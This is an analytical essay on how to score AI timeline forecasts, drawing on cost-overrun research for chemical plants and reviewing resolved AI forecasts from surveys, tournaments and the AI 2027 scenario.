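Observers can ignore very mild slowdowns. If the slowdowns were too small to change whether any future met the deadline, observers could score all 100 futures and would find the correct 50%. If they strictly enforced a condition such as "as fast as technically feasible", they would throw out 35 futures because of pauses that made no difference, and get 38%. So for pauses as small as those of 2026, it is probably better to score the forecast than to void it, unless the milestone misses its date by only a few weeks.

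Observers introduce another bias if they count a forecast as right when AI reaches the milestone in time despite a slowdown, but void it when AI misses the milestone after one. Counting the successes seems reasonable, because AI that arrives in time despite a pause would surely have done so without one. But with the mild slowdowns, observers would count all 50 successes and only the 40 failures in undisturbed futures, so the milestone would seem to arrive in time in 56% of cases.

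Statisticians can correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to under-represented cases. A fast future has a 40% chance of no slowdown, so each undisturbed one counts 2.5 times (1/0.4). Each undisturbed slow future counts about 1.1 times (1/0.9). The 16 fast successes then count as 40 and the 9 slow ones as 10, which restores the original 50 out of 100. To use this method on real forecasts, observers would need to know how likely a slowdown had been in each case. They might estimate it from how fast time horizons were growing beforehand, but they have only one history of AI to learn from, and one set of companies whose pauses are closely linked.

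Another approach is to score the forecast only up to the day of the slowdown. If the forecaster gave a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and a treaty stopped training in January 2028, the milestone's failure to arrive in 2027 still counts, whereas voiding the forecast would discard that evidence. But the forecaster's record would still lack the later years of the scenarios in which AI was advancing fastest, so the selection problem remains.

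An unconditional forecast avoids the problem because observers can score it in every future. If every slowdown in the example prevented arrival by the date, 25 of the 100 futures would reach the milestone in time, and the right forecast would be 25%. But if a forecast is wrong, observers cannot tell from the score alone whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or misjudged governments and companies.

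## What completed engineering projects show

When a chemical plant costs more than planned, its owner can often work out from the accounts how much of the overrun came from a strike and how much from equipment missing from the first design. Engineers have thousands of finished projects to learn from, but they still disagree about whether to predict overruns from a list of possible events or from the features of the project. AI forecasters face a similar choice but have no comparable records.

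### Registers, regressions and hybrids

Engineers can use a *risk register*, a list of possible events with a probability and a cost for each, to set a contingency, which is the allowance for risk in a budget. They add up the expected costs or run a simulation to get a range.

A *parametric model* does without the list and predicts the overrun from the project's features, using a regression on past projects.

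The guide from AACE International covers parametric models, simulation and hybrid methods. The usual hybrid, which guidance from the Australian Government also includes, adds the results of the regression and the register:

total contingency = (systemic % × base estimate) + sum of (probability × impact).

If the base estimate is $1 million and the regression gives 10%, that adds $100,000, and listed events with an expected cost of $50,000 bring the contingency to $150,000. Hollmann lists only the few most serious events, usually fewer than ten, because the regression already reflects the ordinary problems of past projects. He also leaves out events whose impact is all or nothing. Reserving 20% of the cost of a disaster that has a 20% chance is pointless, because the money will be either unnecessary or far too little. He would have senior managers decide whether to reserve the full amount.

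Many companies use another method, *line-item ranging*, which is easy to confuse with a risk register. The team gives a low and a high value for each line of the estimate, such as steel or labour, and a computer draws random values from these ranges and adds them up. Each line is a cost that is certain to occur, so the ranges describe uncertain attributes.

### RAND's pioneer plants

The most detailed evidence for regression comes from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). RAND did the study for the US Department of Energy, which needed to know what it would cost to make fuel from coal and shale. Cost estimates for plants that would do this had risen much faster than inflation for a decade. RAND collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 North American plants, most of which used some technology for the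 first time. The data included 106 usable cost estimates for 40 of these plants, made at different stages of the work.

| Class of estimate | Accuracy usually expected | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | ±40% | 49% |
| 1 | ±30% | 62% |
| 2 | ±20% | 78% |
| 3 | ±10% | 83% |
| 4 (latest) | ±5% | 93% |

These shares exclude what Merrow and colleagues call external factors, which include strikes, bad weather, new regulations and unexpected inflation. People in the industry often blamed overruns on these factors, but when the researchers included them, the factors accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall. Risk events accounted for even less, since that quarter includes inflation. Inflation is an uncertain attribute because prices are certain to change by some amount. Inflation forecasts were wrong for 36 of the 40 plants, whereas unexpected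 regulations affected 10, and strikes, weather and similar events affected 11.

Merrow and colleagues then used regression to explain the remaining three-quarters:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125M − 0.01137S + 0.00111C − 0.0401D.

N is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on commercially unproven technology, M is a rating from 0 to 5 of trouble with chemical impurities, and S is the number of process steps. C is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate covers. D is a rating of how much is still undecided, from 2 for a fully designed plant on a well-studied site to 8 when almost nothing is settled. If the process is still in research and development, the coefficient of D rises to 0.0636.

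For a plant with six steps, a D of 6 and one of the three minor items in its estimate, the ratio is 0.85 if the process is proven and there are no impurities. An estimate of $100 million then implies a final cost of about $118 million. If instead half the cost is for unproven technology, the impurity rating is 3 and the process is still in development, the ratio falls to 0.50 and the final cost is about $200 million. Neither calculation requires guessing which piece of equipment will fail.

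The equation explains 83% of the variation in the ratio. It comes within 5 percentage points of the true ratio for 47% of the estimates, and within 17 points for all of them. Plants whose technology included more unproven steps also tended to perform worse after they opened. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design capacity in the second half of their first year.

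### Do systemic risks dominate?

Hollmann cites this study to support his view that systemic risks, such as new technology and incomplete plans, are the main cause of overruns. The study supports him on the average overrun of pioneer plants, but it does not test whether regression predicts better than a list of events.

Merrow and colleagues subtracted the cost of external events before fitting the equation, so the 83% describes only the remaining variation. They also measured the fit on the same 106 estimates they used to derive the coefficients, after trying many other features. An equation usually does worse on new cases. The companies supplied the ratings after the plants were built, and engineers who remember a large overrun may also remember more trouble with impurities. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects.

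Events that account for a small share of the average overrun can also have a large effect on individual projects. Suppose new technology adds 15% to the estimated cost of every plant, and one plant in ten suffers an event that adds another 50%. The average overrun is 20%, of which the technology accounts for three-quarters. But the technology adds the same percentage at every plant, so all the variation in overruns comes from the event. An owner who budgeted only for the technology would fall short by 5% of the estimated cost on average, but by 50% at one plant in ten.

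Attributes and events can also describe the same problem. For example, an unproven process might corrode its pipes, and the owner would then have to buy a more expensive alloy. A team could list this as an event and, with enough foresight, dozens more. The regression captures their combined effect without anyone having to think of them, which is its main advantage for a first-of-a-kind plant.

### Later evidence from companies and utilities

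Edward Merrow, who led the RAND study, later founded IPA, a consultancy that analyses the results of industrial projects. Munshi's *Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis* reports IPA's finding that about 60% of projects costing more than $20 million used simulation to set their cost contingency. Projects with incomplete plans overran by much more than well-planned ones, but their owners had set aside no more contingency, whether or not they used simulation. The middle 80% of projects ranged from 17% below the estimate to 42% above it, whereas most owners had expected their estimates to be accurate to within 10%.

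Large projects in the chemical industry do even worse, according to Hollmann. He puts the typical overrun at 21%, even after contingency, and says one in ten exceeds its budget by more than 70%. He also cites an IPA result that line-item ranging produces a contingency of about 9%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, regardless of the actual risks.

This evidence counts against line-item ranging but not against risk registers. It favours historical data over judgement more clearly than it favours modelling attributes over modelling events. Line-item ranging already models attributes, and it still fails. The regression differs from it mainly in taking its numbers from past projects instead of the team's judgement. A company could do the same for events such as strikes by recording how often they occurred and what they cost.

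The sources also have commercial interests. IPA sells a risk analysis based on its project database, and Munshi's article recommends it. Hollmann owns a consultancy that advises on risk. IPA and Hollmann may well be right, but both have reason to stress the failures of methods that don't require a consultant's data.

*The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* (Napier and Liu, 2008) provides more favourable evidence for listing events. It covers 11 water projects around Sydney, which cost between A$4 million and A$120 million. For each project, one estimating team held a workshop with the owner, engineers and other experts. The participants gave ranges for the ordinary costs, and a probability and range of impacts for each possible event. A simulation then combined these estimates.

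No project ended more than 4% above its estimate. Ten projects had a full probability curve, and the final cost fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles in nine of them, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated team. If each range had only a 50% chance of containing the final cost, the chance of nine or more doing so would have been about 1%.

The apparently good calibration shows only how well the team estimated the risks it had thought of. Napier and Liu excluded projects with many large changes of scope. They also subtracted the cost of risks that were missing from the model, on the grounds that these were very unlikely and unforeseeable, but omitting an event is one of the main ways a risk register can fail. Some of the ranges were also remarkably narrow, including one from A$45.0 million to A$46.1 million. Six of the projects were alliances, in which the owner and the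 contractors share the risks and work together to meet a target cost, so the estimate may partly have determined the outcome.

*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) also found risk-based estimating more accurate than the method an Australian road authority had used on 52 projects. Unlike AACE International's hybrid, the authority's combined a fixed percentage with *reference class forecasting*, which adds an allowance based on the overruns of similar past projects, whatever their causes. This is close to putting every risk into one broad distribution. But the researchers compared the road projects with a sample of water projects, so the kind of project, not the method, may explain the difference.

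The Sydney results are compatible with the RAND study. Excluding projects with large scope changes probably removed many of those with the greatest systemic risk. A workshop may be enough when the plans are nearly complete and the technology is familiar, but a pioneer plant needs an allowance for problems that workshop participants can't identify.

Both studies in effect scored conditional forecasts, because Merrow and colleagues removed the cost of external events and Napier and Liu removed the cost of unlisted events. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply both to the same projects in advance, then score them against the full final cost, including the cost of strikes and unlisted events.

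### Why simulated ranges can be too narrow

Simulation can produce ranges that are too narrow because unrelated events tend to cancel out. Suppose a team lists 20 independent events, each with a 25% chance of adding 2% to the cost. The average overrun is 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points.

Now suppose each event has a 10% chance if the owner planned the project well and a 40% chance if the owner planned it poorly, with good and poor planning equally likely. Each event still has a 25% chance overall, and the average overrun is still 10%, but the standard deviation rises to about 7 percentage points. Poor planning makes all the events more likely at once, so the events that happen are less likely to be offset by others that don't.

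A longer list widens the difference. If the team splits the same risk into 100 events that each add 0.4%, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points when the events are independent, but only to 6.2 when planning affects them all. A team that assumes independence can become more confident just by making its list more detailed.

IPA finds that a team's median is sometimes reasonable even when the range around it is too narrow, as one would expect if the team wrongly treated parts of the project as independent. By contrast, Williams (2004) argues in *Why Monte Carlo simulations of project networks can mislead* that schedule simulations generally give too wide a range, because most ignore the steps managers take when a project falls behind. The same model may make both errors, since each comes from not representing how the parts of the project affect one another.

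Running more simulations cannot show which correction is right. *Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Quantify the Cost Impact of Systemic Risk*, a South African case study, added systemic risks to the model of a portfolio of projects, which raised the 80th-percentile contingency by 85.6%. The researchers had no validated parametric model to draw on. Adding a source of extra cost to a simulation raises the result, so only the final costs could show whether the larger contingency was more accurate.

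### What carries over to AI

Shared causes widen the range of possible outcomes for AI timelines, as they do for chemical plant projects. Late chip deliveries, failed training runs and two-week pauses will partly average out over several years. But a wrong growth rate affects every year of the forecast, and a wrong estimate of the required capability gives the forecast the wrong endpoint. A forecaster who lists fifty small setbacks and treats them as independent will get a range that is far too narrow.

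Wars and treaties do not average out in this way, because there are few of them and each could cause a long delay. They resemble the all-or-nothing risks that Hollmann leaves out of the contingency. A 10% chance of a ten-year agreement gives an expected delay of 12 months, but the actual delay from the agreement would be either zero or ten years, so a planner would do better to consider the futures with and without an agreement separately.

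The regression is much harder to transfer. Merrow and colleagues estimated their coefficients from 40 plants, and Liu and colleagues list earlier studies that cover 2,221 projects. There are no such cases for the Automated Coder, and using the RAND coefficients would not help, because the equation works only for plants similar to those in the sample. For a plant with the worst possible ratings and 19 process steps, it gives a ratio below zero, which would mean that the original estimate had been negative.

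Overruns are also measured against a plan. A plant has a site, a design and a budget, and its owner decides what it should produce. An AI milestone has no agreed plan or scope, and the several companies pursuing it may change their methods at any time. It can therefore be late only relative to someone's forecast.

AI timelines are also much more uncertain than the schedules of engineering projects. Munshi reports that the middle 80% of completed projects took between 4% less and 55% more time than scheduled, so the upper end of that range is about 1.6 times the lower end. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, a ratio of about 33. A method that improves a plant's schedule by a few months would make little noticeable difference to a forecast that wide.

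The cost overruns of pioneer plants do not imply that AI will arrive late. Hollmann describes pressure on estimators to keep figures low, because a high estimate can stop a project and leave the team without jobs. An AI forecaster usually has no project to get approved. New technology can also either slow progress or speed it up. An unproven process mostly adds costs to a plant with a fixed output, whereas a new training method might bring an AI milestone forward by years.

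## What resolved AI forecasts show

RAND could compare cost estimates with final costs because companies had finished the plants. Under most definitions, nobody has yet built AGI, so most forecasts of its date are still open. But researchers can already score forecasts of smaller things, such as a benchmark result or a company's revenue a year or two ahead. When those forecasts are wrong, researchers can also ask whether the cause was an event nobody allowed for or a misjudged attribute, such as a growth rate.

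### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On four questions about AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

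| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under the logarithmic rule described earlier, scores closer to zero are better. For the Olympiad result,

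experts: ln 0.086 = −2.45; superforecasters: ln 0.023 = −3.77.

The gap of 1.32 corresponds to a ratio of 3.7 between the two probabilities. The ratios for all four questions multiply to 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the questions were independent. But the same improvements in AI probably raised all four results. If a single trend decided all of them, the four questions are effectively one test, and the strength of the evidence is closer to the average ratio of about 3.

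More generally, if the results of n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. At a correlation of 0.8, twenty AI benchmarks are worth 1.2.

Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was only 0.01 million. The people who underestimated AI were therefore not simply sceptical about technology.

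Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule accounts for events such as wars or new laws, so both will score well in any period without them. This makes the result a poor guide to forecasts that look decades ahead.

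### The current expert panel

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel from November and December 2025. The survey included LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems, which the institute says guarantees a result of at least 33% for 2026.

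This is a clear miss, but the benchmark makes it look larger than it was. The set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. One reader pointed out that when the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some AI could solve. The problems also change over time. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, perhaps on a different set, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

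In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was 18 minutes short of the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left.

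The forecast of 3.4 hours implies that time horizons would double about every seven months. That was the average rate since 2019, but more recently time horizons had doubled about every four months. The experts seem to have expected the faster trend to end.

Their answer to another question implies an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take between two and a half and three years. It is unclear from the medians alone whether the experts were allowing for wars and regulation, expected technical progress to slow, or answered the two questions without checking one against the other. The two medians may also come from different people.

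### One-year forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
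|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
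| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right. On Cybench, some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because these would draw attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark where AI fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI finds this slightly puzzling and suggests it may be chance. However, all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, so meeting the forecast of 88% required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined.

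The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure that was too low, since the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Forecasters also underestimated growth. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

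The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A model could qualify for the higher chemical, biological and nuclear rating either by helping an expert devise a new kind of threat or by giving substantial help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters thought the first was too difficult, and were probably right, but they did not expect AI to manage the second. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

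People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy likewise showed no correlation with views about long-term risks. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

Forecasts were again too low in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was already 94% in September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also came to think he should have treated a rise from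 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling.

Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. One participant in the 2025 survey writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

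Some forecasters grade their own predictions without using probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. This 48% hit rate would be excellent if the forecasters had thought each prediction about 48% likely, but poor if they had been nearly certain. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four that can't be settled yet.

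### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks AI researchers when various tasks will become feasible. In a paper on the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues report that respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. These milestones are hard to score because someone has to judge whether a particular demonstration shows that AI can do the whole task.

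The most striking possible miss is in mathematics. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the result, and doing so could take several years. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas.

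The survey's AGI questions have not resolved, but the answers show how much the wording matters. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that respondents in December 2024 gave 2042 as the year when machines were 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be much closer. If machines meet both definitions in 2045, the first forecast will be three years off and the second more than fifty, and the difference will come from the wording rather than from a war or law that the respondents overlooked.

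The published dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. AI Impacts notes that it has to fit a curve to each person's few numbers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The respondents may not be typical, because only about 10% of the people invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

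### How AI 2027 has held up

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many specific numbers for 2025 and 2026, and its authors have graded these predictions themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If an advance that takes eight months in the scenario actually takes 12, the pace is 8/12, or 67%.

In 2025, progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, averaged across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

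The individual results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph that the project published, because the graph contained an error.
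- The speed-up of software research by AI was behind schedule, mainly because the project now thinks it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress may not explain the whole increase, because the project had also removed older predictions from the comparison. These included its predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the very inaccurate SWE-bench forecast.

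Its August review also identified an event that had not happened. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026. The project thinks it would probably have heard if this had occurred. But a scenario has to describe one future, and the authors never said how likely this event was, so its absence cannot show that they were badly calibrated.

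The overall pace is not a fair test of their calibration either. Todd points out that the scenario described their most likely date, which was earlier than their median. Kokotajlo made the same point in a post on X, quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. He wrote that the project's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and had since become a bit longer.

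By November, AI progress may have been ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, quoted by thezvi, says that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, the speedup had already reached the level the scenario predicted for five months later. Outsiders can't check these estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence from their report on the grounds that it would help competitors.

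### Why a moving median is not a miss

A forecaster may change a date without having been wrong, since time passing without the event is evidence. In June 2026, Metaculus users put the median date for the first weakly general AI at 23 June 2028, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before November 2026. If November arrives without such a system and forecasters learn nothing else, they should remove that 25% and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The new median is then the old 62.5th percentile, around the end of 2029, which is about a year and a half later. Someone who saw only the two medians might think the original forecast had failed.

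Repeated revisions in the same direction can still reveal a problem, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier should do so at once. In the four AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and 2042 in the next three. This is weak evidence that forecasters reacted slowly, because all three revisions would go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, and each survey had different respondents.

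The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed AI would help less with research up to that point. Kokotajlo gave a simpler reason for longer timelines in his post on X, saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In November 2026 Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR had found a larger speed-up than he expected. The dates moved later and then earlier mainly because estimates of AI's help with research changed, not because of any war, law or treaty.

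Checking the inputs to a long-range forecast can sometimes reveal a mistake before the forecast date arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median of about 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report now looks some twenty years too late. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would improve. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the rate turned out to be about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had based her figure mainly on progress on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had also said she was least sure of this input.

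### Events or attributes?

The table below classifies the main misses by their most likely cause. "Inferred" in the last column marks causes judged from the figures rather than stated by the forecasters or graders.

| Forecast | AI progress compared with the forecast | Most likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, four AI results | Faster | Growth rate | Inferred |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | Faster | Growth rate, exaggerated by a small and changing set of problems | Inferred |
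| 2025 survey, Cybench | Faster | Growth rate, and doubt that companies would publish | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey, revenue | Faster | Growth rate, and an old starting figure | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey, biological and related risks | Faster | Required level | Inferred |
| 2025 survey and *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | Slower | Growth rate near the top of the scale | Inferred |
| *AI 2027*, published graph of time horizons | Slower | Model form (an error in the graph) | AI Futures Project |
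| *AI 2027*, speed-up of software research | Slower | Starting level | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*, Chinese consolidation | Has not happened | Risk event | Inferred |
| AI Impacts, famous problem in mathematics | Faster, if the proof is valid | Required level | Inferred, partly from Todd's account of his own miss |
| Cotra's 2020 report | Faster, so far | Growth rate | Astral Codex Ten |

Question wording does not appear to be the main cause of any of these misses, although it can make a forecast impossible to score, as with OpenAI's discarded persuasion rating. The table contains only one risk event, which the forecasters included in their forecasts and which has not occurred.

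None of the missed forecasts is best explained by a disruption that forecasters left out. Such a disruption would have made AI progress slower than expected, but in most cases it was faster. The clearest cases of slower-than-expected progress, on SWE-bench and research speed-up, concern 2025, before the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

An unexpected event could also have sped AI up, but the classification is less certain for such events. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the 2022 tournament closed, and a boom in AI investment followed. At the end of 2024, a single OpenAI model, o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A forecaster in 2022 could have listed "a product sets off an investment boom" or "a new training method works" as risk events. Some of what people now describe as a faster growth rate may therefore be the result of favourable events that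 forecasters failed to list.

The record is also too short to show that disruptions are unimportant. If a major disruption, such as a war over Taiwan, has a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of none in the four years after October 2022 is 82%, compared with 96% at a rate of 1%. Four years without one is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, and adding more benchmarks from the same years would not strengthen it.

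### A test of the two approaches

None of these records compares forecasters who listed events with forecasters who concentrated on attributes. A fair comparison would give the same people the same questions and vary only the format. For each question, a randomly chosen half of the forecasters would list the events that could delay or speed up the milestone, estimate each event's probability and effect, and combine these estimates with a forecast for a world without the events. The other half would spend the same time on uncertain attributes, such as growth rates and required levels, and then draw a single distribution. The time should be equal because people who think for longer may forecast better in either format. Reassigning forecasters at random for each question would ensure that nearly everyone used both formats.

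Every forecaster would give both an unconditional forecast and one that assumes no major disruption, with "major" defined in advance by observable actions. Observers could score the unconditional forecasts in every case and use the scores to compare the formats. The conditional forecasts and the probabilities of the listed events would help show where the errors came from. If forecasters in both formats did equally well when nothing disrupted progress, but those who listed events did better overall, listing events would probably be the reason. The organisers would still have to account for the undisturbed cases not being a random sample.

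The test would need many questions. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster who allowed for a possible war gave a 36% chance of arrival within five years, and one who ignored it gave 50%. If 36% is correct, the average advantage in logarithmic score is

0.36 × ln(0.36/0.50) + 0.64 × ln(0.64/0.50) = 0.04

per question. The better forecaster would need about 130 independent questions to have a 95% chance of the higher total. A set of 130 AI milestones would not be enough, because one war could delay them all. The organisers would have to include other fields, such as reactor openings and drug approvals, where different events cause the delays. The results might then say less about AI.

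AI forecasters could make the experiment cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Separate copies of one system could answer the same question in both formats without remembering the other answer, which a person cannot do. However, the AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which the event format depends on.

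A smaller version could use the institute's existing panel. In spring 2026 the institute asked panellists both when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040. If it randomly varied which question came first, it could learn within weeks whether thinking about obstacles changes the date people give. Finding out whether any change makes their forecasts more accurate would take years.
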